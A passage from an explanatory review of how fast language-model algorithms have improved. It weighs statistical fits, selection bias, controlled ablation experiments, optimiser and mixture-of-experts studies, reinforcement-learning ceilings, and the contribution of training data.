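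The other difficulty is that compute rises with time. Suppose each year's leading model uses 4.1 times as much compute as the last, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, and has 13% lower reducible loss. If the scaling exponent is 0.10, the extra compute explains the whole improvement. If the exponent is 0.05, compute explains about half of it, and algorithmic progress must be equivalent to another 4.1-fold increase in compute each year. Both explanations fit the leading models perfectly. Telling them apart requires models that depart from the trend, such as small models released late in the period.

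A new architecture with a steeper scaling line causes the same confusion. Its advantage grows with scale, but fitting a formula with a single exponent makes that growth look like an effect of the date. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this explains most of the measured trend. In experiments described in the next section, they reconstruct much of the 22,000× gain from a few innovations.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes on AI safety, took up their argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and concluded that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. A commenter replied that many models after 2018 differ in date and compute, so Ho and colleagues' fit should have found no progress if later models with the same compute were no better.

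The reply is partly right. Byrnes agrees that newer models do much better with the same compute, so the trend can't be only an artefact. But the commenter also conceded that the results are very noisy because time and compute are so closely correlated in the data. The fits also suggest that the data can't distinguish well between different formulas. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula explained about 91% of the variation in models left out of the fit, and versions with different kinds of scaling exponent, including ones that change over time, typically explained 88–91%.

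### When better algorithms and bigger budgets go together

Even if the gain were the same at every scale, differences between laboratories could make the estimated rate wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

For example, suppose that loss depends only on the quantity of text, with a true exponent of 0.30 and no irreducible part. In a given year, one laboratory trains on ten times as much text as another. If their algorithms are equally good, the larger run has half the loss, and an analyst comparing the two finds the correct exponent. If the laboratory with more text also uses it twice as efficiently, its loss is lower still. The analyst, who can't see the difference in efficiency, attributes the whole reduction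 in loss to the extra text and gets an exponent of 0.39 instead of 0.30.

Suppose the typical laboratory triples its text and doubles its efficiency from one year to the next. An analyst whose exponent is too high will attribute most of the improvement to the extra text and too little to algorithms, while one whose exponent is too low will attribute too much to algorithms.

| Efficiency of the laboratory with more text | Estimated exponent | Estimated yearly progress (true value 2×) |
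|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 0.39 | 1.3× |
| Equal | 0.30 | 2× |
| Half as high | 0.21 | 4.3× |

Whitfill proved that the bias has this direction under mild conditions, then simulated its size using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quantity of text and the hidden quality of the algorithms was +0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumes laboratories differ.

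The real correlation could be positive or negative. If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, published rates are too low. But if companies with better algorithms can release leading models without scaling up as far as their rivals, the rates are too high.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence for the second possibility. The exponent for text is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If bias explained the whole difference, Ho and colleagues would have overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and a halving time of eight months would become six years. Anson Ho has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

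Whitfill may be conceding too much, because the two exponents measure different things. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss that comes from limited text. Ho and colleagues mostly left out the irreducible loss, so their exponent describes how a larger total falls. If the text-limited part is a tenth of that total, an exponent of 0.37 for the part appears as 0.037 for the total. The estimated yearly improvement shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two, which is the rate of progress, doesn't change. Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as a first pass and says the results could differ for many other reasons.

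His general point still holds, and later evidence shows that laboratories differ widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times as efficiently. Because they estimate each developer's average efficiency separately, lasting differences between companies shouldn't bias their rate of about 3.5× a year, but differences between one company's own models still could. After they accounted for date and developer, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

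Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments in which researchers choose compute and algorithms independently. If that isn't possible, he suggests finding an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing their algorithms.

### Amodei's guess of fourfold a year

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei mentions a 2020 paper from his team that put algorithmic progress at about 1.68× a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. He thought progress had probably sped up since then, noted that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware, and guessed that the current rate was about 4× a year.

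This baffled Byrnes. Seven years at 4× a year comes to about 16,000×, and even on a generous reading he thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000× over that period. Byrnes thinks improvements in the learning algorithm since 2018 probably account for less than 10×, not counting the Transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's advice.

He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips perform 60% of the operations they are theoretically capable of. The company triples its number of chips, and utilisation drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%. They might fairly call this a 1.5× improvement, but the company now performs three times as many operations as it did originally. Multiplying the threefold growth in chips by the 1.5× improvement would overstate the total increase as 4.5×.

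New chips create a similar problem. If a chip can work with less precise numbers, engineers have to adapt the training software to benefit from it, and the saving could then count as both better hardware and better algorithms.

Commenters replied on several points:

- One argued that Amodei was describing the current rate and hadn't said that it was 4× all along. Byrnes reworded his essay slightly but doubted that progress was much slower in 2020, when there should have been more easy improvements left to find. Another commenter thought a large acceleration quite plausible.
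- One collected published utilisation figures: 30% for a model from 2019, 46% for one from 2022, and about 40% for Meta's large models of 2024 and 2025. These were meant to show that Byrnes had overestimated the gains from this kind of engineering, but they also support his suspicion, since they suggest that engineers mostly work to stop utilisation from falling.
- A member of Gundlach's team pointed out that their study, on which Byrnes relied for his low estimate, covers innovations only up to mid-2023. It leaves out several later ones that the team considers important. Byrnes had originally estimated 3–5× for the learning algorithm and raised this to 10× after the discussion.

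Double counting is a plausible explanation, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it. Amodei's wording also leaves open whether the 4× includes cheaper hardware. If it does, and hardware improves by about 30% a year, the remaining factor is about 3×, which is close to several estimates in the table.

A company that wants to know how much more it can get for its money can reasonably count every repair, but it is a mistake to multiply the result by the growth in operations actually performed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get roughly 10× a year of effective compute. It defines the algorithmic factor by the compute needed to reach a given performance, which avoids Byrnes's objection, but the multiplication is still valid only if the algorithmic gain doesn't depend on how much compute developers use.

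### GPT-2 for 73 dollars

Byrnes tested his view against nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy. In early 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 chips. Karpathy estimates that this cost about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight chips, for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or by half every nine months.

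That is very close to the published halving times for algorithms, but it measures money and includes cheaper hardware. Byrnes tentatively splits the 600 like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.3× |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | 1.26× |
| Optimisations for the chips and set-up | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better training text | 8× | 1.35× |

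Only the total of 600 is a measurement. The hardware factor comes from a general trend in prices, and Byrnes chose the other three to make the product match the total, without checking them in detail. He also notes that newer chips suit Transformers better in ways the price trend may not capture, in which case the other factors would account for less of the total.

If the split is roughly right, the learning algorithm and the text together reduced the operations needed by a factor of 40, or 1.7× a year. This is well below Anson Ho's 10× and somewhat below the 2.7× implied by a halving time of 8.4 months. The comparison probably gives a low figure, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and its performance is easy to match by current standards. A gain that appears only in much larger models would hardly show up in a $73 training run.

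## What controlled training experiments show

Newer published models generally use more compute, but an experimenter can separate the effects of compute and algorithms by training an old algorithm and a new one at the same series of compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models to trace the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' trend to particular innovations. Most of the gain they could account for came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute, and they had to extrapolate a long way to estimate it.

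### The models and the runs

The team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Every model was trained on C4, a large collection of web text, in passages of 128 tokens, with 40 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, training compute ranged from a little under 10¹⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

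The experiments compared three designs. The modern Transformer has the components that developers now use by default. The 2017-style Transformer reverses four later refinements, which brings it close to the original design. The LSTM mostly follows a strong recipe from 2017, the year the Transformer appeared.

For each design, the team tried eight step sizes at each of eleven model widths, using short runs with 5% of the full amount of text. They then fitted a rule that predicts the best step size for a model of any size, and used it in the full runs.

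### One change at a time

A separate set of experiments changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every version could reach. This is a reducible loss of 3.4, given an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each sub-network | Normalisation after it | 1.87× |
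| AdamW | SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for the step size | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

(An activation is the non-linear function applied inside a network. Rotary encoding lets attention take account of how far apart two tokens are.)

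No single change reaches 2×. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an innovation generally report larger gains from it than later papers do, and larger gains than the team measured in its own experiments. A total based on the gains reported in the original papers will therefore probably be too high.

Multiplying the gains gives an even higher estimate. If the four refinements that separate the two Transformers acted independently, the modern one should be 3.55× as efficient as the other, but the fitted scaling lines give only 1.33×. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the separate estimates predicts a gain of 21.7×, while the fitted lines give 7.9×.

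Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. An ablation that reverts one component measures this mismatch along with the component's own contribution. Similarly, they point out that Adam helps Transformers, but the best LSTMs of the time mostly used plain SGD or another older method.

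The gains clearly overlap, but probably by less than these figures suggest. The 21.7 is the 3.55 multiplied by a gain of about 6 for moving from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer, so the two comparisons show the same shortfall twice. The methods also differ, since the single-change gains come from individual training curves and the combined gains come from lines fitted to many runs. When the team used individual curves for the combined gain too, the four refinements together gave 2.7×. That is about a quarter below the predicted 3.55×, whereas the 1.33× from fitted lines is almost two-thirds below it.

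Overlap complicates both accounts. A multiplier that depends on the rest of the recipe can't simply be multiplied with the others, and a component that does harm only alongside certain other components can't be identified as a fault by examining it alone.

### Different slopes

The full runs gave these constants for the reducible loss, aC^(−α):

| Design | Scaling exponent α | Constant a |
|---|---|---|
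| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The LSTM's line is clearly shallower than the modern Transformer's. With these constants, the two lines meet near 10¹³ FLOP, which is less compute than any of the runs used, and the gap widens as compute increases. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the 2017 compute frontier, the factor is about 77.

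Only the first of these gains is well within the measured range. According to the fitted formula, an LSTM needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a reducible loss of 2.5, which is probably several times the compute used to train the largest LSTM in the study.

The lines for the two Transformers are almost parallel. From this, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that none of the four refinements changes the exponent noticeably. This is reasonable, although two refinements could change the slope in opposite directions and cancel out. Taken literally, the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would still double the modern design's advantage between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

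A difference in slope between architectures goes against some older findings. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures left the steepness of the curve unchanged, but their language experiments compared an LSTM with another recurrent network, so they couldn't show what happens when attention replaces recurrence. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a translation study by Bansal and colleagues (2022), which found little difference between Transformers and a hybrid of LSTM and Transformer. Both the Hestness and Bansal studies plotted error against data, not compute. The closest precedent is a study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol (2021), in which Transformers had a steeper line than LSTMs.

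The simple multiplier account seems to fit the later refinements roughly, but not the change of architecture. The slopes are what we would expect if the LSTM's limited memory does more harm as models improve, though the slopes alone aren't enough to establish that memory is the fault.

### Extending the lines to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, to compare their results with the 22,000-fold gain. They divided the total into three steps.

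| Step | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style Transformer with Kaplan's split between model size and text | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's split | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes treated as scale-invariant | about 2.6× | 12% |
| All three | about 3,360× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. The team calculated the second step from the loss formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted, without training any models. The third step is roughly the 1.33× gain from the refinements multiplied by a factor of 2 that other papers report for mixture-of-experts.

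The published constants allow a check on the first two steps together. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2017-style Transformer has a reducible loss of 0.81. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, or 1,400 times as much. Because the constants are rounded, this agrees well with the product 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300.

The estimate depends heavily on which model has the 2023 compute budget. If the LSTM has it, its reducible loss is 1.31, and the Transformer reaches that loss with 230 times less compute. The total then falls from 3,360× to about 600×. The paper's formal definition fixes the older algorithm's budget, which would favour the smaller figure. The larger figure is appropriate for a comparison with Ho and colleagues, because their formula calculates how much compute an older algorithm would need to match a newer model.

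This leaves a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better training text, better tokenization, an error in their slope or many small innovations could explain it. The gap may also be smaller, since Ho and colleagues' preferred halving time implies a gain of about 7,400, roughly twice the experimental total.

The total gain for small models is far lower. At a reducible loss of 3.4, multiplying the measured 7.9× by estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and tokenization (1.6×) gives 75.8×. Without the datasets and tokenization, the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP may be only about 20×, which is less than the 32× improvement in chips that would have followed from a decade of Moore's law.

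The first version of the paper reported a total of 6,930× and attributed 91% of the gains to the two scale-dependent changes. The latest version halves the total but still attributes 88% of it to them, so the revision affected the total much more than the conclusion that these two changes account for most of the gains.

### How reliable the slope is

The extrapolation from the largest runs to the 2023 budget covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute, so a small error in the slope has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by widening and narrowing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, or 0.0065, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

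They also changed the exponent without adjusting the constant a, which widened the range to between 17× and 2.16 million×. Those lines no longer pass through the measured losses, so the narrower range is more useful. It still includes both the original 22,000× and a figure 45 times smaller. Varying the assumed irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 made much less difference.

The LSTM's fitted exponent has an error of only 0.001, but a larger worry is that the LSTM may not have had the best settings. Gundlach and colleagues searched for its step sizes in the same way as for the Transformers, and checked two other choices. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5, so they left it out. Two layers did worse than one at every scale. But most of the remaining settings came from the 2017 recipe, whereas the Transformer's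 settings have benefited from years of work across the field. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little literature on how to scale an LSTM.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, adjusting the step size alone made a widely used AdamW recipe up to twice as efficient. Poor settings that halved the LSTM's efficiency at every model size would shift its line without changing the slope, whereas settings that became worse as the model grew would make the line shallower.

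*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* illustrates this second problem. Three newer optimisers held a steady lead over AdamW, but it quickly vanished when the researchers used the smallest model's settings at every size. Anyone who saw only those runs would conclude that the newer optimisers scale badly.

Poor settings may also have affected the LSTM's slope. To produce the whole difference in slope, they would have to waste another factor of 3.6 with every hundredfold increase in compute. The optimiser experiments found no effect that large, so an LSTM with ideal settings would probably still have a shallower line. But poor settings could easily explain a quarter of the gap, which would be enough to bring the total down to 485×.

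Other weaknesses in the study have the opposite effect. Passages of 128 tokens are too short to reveal the LSTM's difficulties with longer text. A straight line also underestimates the compute the LSTM would need at large scale if its loss levels off above the irreducible loss, which might happen because its memory has a fixed size.

The list of innovations is also incomplete, since it stops in 2023 and leaves out everything before the LSTM recipe. Adding the estimates for datasets and tokenization would raise the large-scale total to about 16,000×, close to the original 22,000×. But this holds only if the gains multiply, which the team's ablations give reason to doubt.

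### Optimisers whose lead shrinks

Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same exponents for SGD and AdamW, so they treat the choice of optimiser as scale-invariant. A larger comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a more complicated pattern. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped, then fitted rules to predict good settings for the largest models.

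Most of the twofold speed-ups claimed for newer optimisers disappeared once AdamW was tuned equally well. The best of them trained the smallest models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but the largest only 1.1 times as fast, and at that size they no longer improved the average score on a set of standard tests.

For a model of fixed size, however, the optimiser's speed-up grew with the amount of training text. Doubling the compute budget would reduce this advantage if the extra compute went to a larger model, but increase it if the compute went to more text. The gain can therefore be described as a function of compute alone, f(C), only if developers follow a fixed rule for splitting the budget between model size and training text.

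*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives another reason to consider optimisers separately. Methods that use only the sign of each gradient could beat AdamW with large batches in small models, but lost that advantage in a model with 720 million parameters. MARS and AdEMAMix still had a large lead at that size. Wen and colleagues ranked the optimisers differently, and attribute the disagreement mainly to batch sizes and settings.

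These effects are hard to measure partly because they are small and the loss curves are nearly flat. Some estimates put the scaling exponent for language as low as 0.05, at which a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. Modest tuning errors can therefore create or remove a lead of 1.1× or 1.4×.

Better optimisers fit the multiplier account well if their lead holds steady at 1.4×, as it did with carefully scaled settings. Neither account predicted a shrinking lead, if the lead does shrink. This might happen because larger models are easier to train with AdamW, which leaves less for a better optimiser to correct, but neither comparison tested this.

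### 63% a year or nothing

Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates of 63% and 0% both apply to a hypothetical series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers. The design stays the same, but each year's model uses more compute, in line with the historical growth of training budgets.

Measured against LSTMs, the gain grows by about 63% a year if compute budgets grow about 3.5-fold a year. It grows because the Transformer has a scaling exponent of 0.093 and the LSTM has one of 0.067, so every doubling of the Transformer's budget multiplies the compute that an LSTM would need by an extra factor of about 1.3.

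The gain over ordinary Transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues call dense, stays at 2× from the first year onward, so its growth rate is 0%. Dense Transformers have the same slope in this calculation, and the mixture-of-experts design contributes a constant factor. The multiplier account cannot explain two such different rates, because a factor that depends only on the date would give the same growth rate against either reference.

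However, the team trained no mixture-of-experts models, so the 0% depends partly on their assumption that the factor of 2 is the same at every budget.

### Mixture-of-experts

*Towards Greater Leverage*, a study from Ant Group (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the factor isn't constant. The researchers trained over 300 models to compare mixture-of-experts designs with dense Transformers. Their main experiments used budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than a thousand times that of Gundlach and colleagues' largest run.

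In one set of experiments on mixture-of-experts models, researchers kept the number of operations per token fixed and varied the total number of experts from 2 to 256. At every compute budget, loss fell as the share of experts used per token shrank, down to 0.8%, the lowest tested. The advantage over a dense model also grew with the budget.

For a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, their fitted formula predicts a gain of about 4.6× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7.2× at 10²² FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about a quarter. To test this prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores using about a seventh of the compute.

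If the formula is right, the 0% growth rate is too low. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, this design's gain over dense Transformers would rise by about 15% a year without further invention, far below the 63% measured against LSTMs. The gain at a 2023 budget would also be well above 2×, which would raise the total of 3,360×. However, mixture-of-experts models this sparse were not yet common in 2023.

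Other work is less clear. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, a gain of about 1.7×. That is much closer to Gundlach and colleagues' factor than to Tian and colleagues' 4.6×, and different degrees of sparsity may explain much of the gap. A more theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. The evidence for a growing gain comes mostly from one group, whose single large test used a design that the formula had already predicted would be efficient.

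A growing gain would count against the simple multiplier account but would give little support to the hindrance account. Tian and colleagues found that adding experts kept helping, but they found no point at which a dense model stops improving and no particular fault in it. One could call a model's lack of more inactive experts a hindrance, but that would only restate the finding that a sparser model did better.

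### Sorting innovations by their dependence on compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* focuses on whether an advance's gains stay constant or grow with compute. Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at high compute. They first used published results to classify well-known innovations. The compute-dependent group included the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent group included layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention.

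They estimated a gain of 20× to 50× for the Transformer from the translation results in the original 2017 paper. This is of the same order as the 77× that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2017 budgets, and well above the 7.2× from Ho and colleagues' statistical model. The agreement is only rough, because the translation comparison involved different tasks and rival systems, including a combination of several convolutional networks.

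Sanderson and colleagues then tested five of the innovations in two sizes of a small open-source version of GPT-2. Every run lasted 50,000 steps.

| Change to the basic model | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three of the above | 3.48× | 1.80× |
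| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

These results only loosely fit the paper's division into compute-independent and compute-dependent changes, though the paper presents them as confirming it. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.48× to 1.80× when the model roughly doubled in size. The effect of the compute-dependent changes moved in the predicted direction, but only from harmful to roughly neutral, so the experiment never reached a scale at which they helped.

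The reported gain of 0.96× for sparse attention in the larger model also conflicts with the paper's own method. The paper defines the gain by how soon a modified model reaches the unmodified model's final loss, so a model that ends below that loss must have a gain of at least 1. The model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified model. The result for multi-query attention has the same problem, by a narrower margin. If the losses are correct, the 0.96× is wrong, sparse attention did help in the larger model, and the paper's case is stronger than it appears from the table.

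Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The runs also stopped long before the roughly 600,000 steps that the full model normally needs, and Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two methods can change before training ends. Such short runs would overstate the benefit of a change that mainly speeds up early learning.

Multiplying the three separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger one, both within about 7% of the measured values. Sanderson and colleagues added components to a plain model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a modern one, and components may overlap less when each fixes a separate weakness in a basic design. It may also matter that FlashAttention barely affects the loss, so the test effectively involves only two components.

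Sanderson and colleagues observe that the compute-dependent advances all alter attention, though they warn that the pattern may be accidental. Mixture-of-experts doesn't fit the pattern, because it normally replaces the sub-networks between the attention layers and leaves attention unchanged. The correction to Kaplan's advice doesn't fit either, because it changed only how developers divide their budgets. No one has yet found a common mechanism behind scale-dependent gains, if one exists.

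### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

The clearest cases of changes that affect the final level of performance come from reinforcement learning, where many other changes affect only the speed of reaching it. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems. Using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling on performance, and replacing the rule that turns successes and failures into parameter updates also raised it by a large margin.

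By contrast, changing how the chips that generate attempts coordinate with the chips that train on them left the ceiling almost unchanged but made progress much faster. Khatri and colleagues attribute the speedup to less idle time. Because they measure compute in GPU-hours, a gain like this can come from using chips better without saving any FLOP.

Some changes, such as larger batches and longer answers, made training slower at first but better later. A model allowed 32,000 tokens per answer lagged behind one limited to 14,000 early in training but overtook it with enough compute. A researcher with little compute would have chosen the worse method in both cases.

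The team then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. Most of the differences in the ceiling disappeared. Removing the precision fix, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 on the original recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model on the new one. Going back to the old update rule also barely changed the ceiling, although it slowed progress. Repeated runs of the same recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02, so small effects on the ceiling could have gone unnoticed.

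Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite in their Transformers, where reverting a single component did more harm than its share of the combined gain. Reverting a component in the reinforcement learning recipe did less harm than its original benefit would suggest, because other components now protected against the same instability. Multiplying separate gains gives the wrong combined gain in both cases, but for different reasons, and it takes a different experiment to detect each error.

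The first set of results strongly supports the hindrance account, because the numerical mismatch is an identifiable fault that, according to the fitted curves, more training would not have overcome. The second set shows that the ceiling came from the combination of precision and update rule, since fixing either one could remove most of the obstacle in the smaller model. In a larger mixture-of-experts model, the precision fix still helped even with the new update rule, so a fix that looks redundant at one scale may be needed at another.

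## How much of the gain comes from better training data

Experiments that train old and new methods on the same text can't measure what better text contributes. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, took their factor of 3 for datasets from other papers. But developers have changed their training text at least as much as their models, moving from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text, some of it written by paid experts or generated by other models.

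Beren Millidge, a researcher with experience of training language models, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He wants them to split progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of crediting algorithms with everything that compute can't explain. His clearest example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. (Qwen3's datasets are also bigger, so this comparison mixes the quality of the text with its quantity.)

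He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average human IQ scores. A model trained on large amounts of exam-like material will do well on exams, even if it is no better at learning. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 than such a model, but nobody tests for that.

Millidge says he is relying on experience, not detailed evidence. He proposed a test: training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 text and 2025 text, with the same compute each time. He expected most of the gain to come from the text.

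### Six years of recipes and text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a publicly documented model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and include the architecture, optimiser and other training settings.

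The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

Loss on one dataset isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain (1.51× a year), and six years of better recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× a year).

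The reported gain from data is 12.0-fold, which is 3.24 times the 3.7-fold gain from recipes. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total and recipes for one-third.

The experiment mainly measures text quality. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is large enough for that, so the newer collections gained little from being bigger. Their resemblance to the tests may have inflated their results, since UltraFineWeb's classifier selects text that improves measured performance.

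### Why the two gains don't multiply to 44

The joint rate for data and recipes is 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44× (12.0 × 3.7). Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the two effects are mostly independent, because a formula that adds a contribution from the data to one from the recipe explains 88% of the variance in test scores.

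Gains that add in score multiply in compute if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination of recipe and data. If ten times the compute always adds 10 points, the new recipe alone adds 5.7 points and the new data alone adds 10.8. Together they would add 16.5 points if the gains were additive, but a joint compute gain of 15× corresponds to only 11.8 points.

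An additive formula fitted to these four scores (0, 5.7, 10.8 and 11.8) still explains about 94% of their variance, so a figure of 88% is compatible with a large overlap between the gains from the newest recipe and the newest data. In this example, switching to the new recipe gives only about 1.25× on the new text, and switching to the new text gives about 4× with the new recipe.

The tests could also explain part of the overlap. If scores rise slowly while a model is barely better than guessing and faster afterwards, gaining the same number of points takes a smaller multiple of compute once scores are rising faster. The combined gain would then be less than 44× even if the contributions to the score added up exactly. Test scores are also noisier than loss, although Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting values to reduce the noise.

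At a joint rate of 1.57× a year, the compute requirement halves every 18 months. This is much slower than most estimates from published models, but close to the 1.7× implied by Byrnes's rough split of the savings in nanochat. Both rates come from comparisons that start from GPT-2 and use small training runs. The period also ends in 2025, before the recent acceleration in OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that their loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

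### Making more compute usable

Patel and Han warn against concluding that data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 and that work on models mattered much less. They suggest that model research may have contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, rather than by reaching the same performance with fewer operations. As models, texts, training runs and chip clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, or training becomes too slow to be practical. They count mixture-of-experts, sparse attention, better normalisation and initialisation, and FlashAttention among the innovations that eased these problems.

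An old model has been compared to a sailboat and a new one to a container ship. The ship can carry far more cargo, so it can take anything that might be useful, while a sailboat's crew has to choose carefully. The ship also stays upright in rough water, though it isn't necessarily faster.

Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) describes a fault that a small experiment would miss. Attention calculates each relevance score from two lists of numbers, the current token's query and an earlier token's key. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Larger models add up more products, so the scores can grow. An exponential function then magnifies the differences between the scores until the numbers exceed what low-precision arithmetic can handle and training becomes unstable. A technique called QK norm prevents this by rescaling the queries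 and keys. According to Millidge, it has little effect on the loss of small models but is vital for training large ones.

This is very close to the hindrance account, and it comes from someone who trains models. But the experiment doesn't test that account. The newer recipe would have the same 3.7× advantage at 10¹⁹ FLOP whether GPT-2's recipe fails completely at 10²³ FLOP or stays a constant factor behind. We would expect a small gain from recipes if model research mostly removed obstacles to larger runs, but also if it didn't achieve very much.

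A direct test would train both recipes on the same text with far more compute and check whether the older one becomes unstable or levels off. A smaller test might also work, because Millidge thinks most bottlenecks are inefficiencies that start small and compound with scale, not sudden limits. If so, the newer recipe's lead should grow somewhat even across small compute budgets.

### One recipe, many datasets

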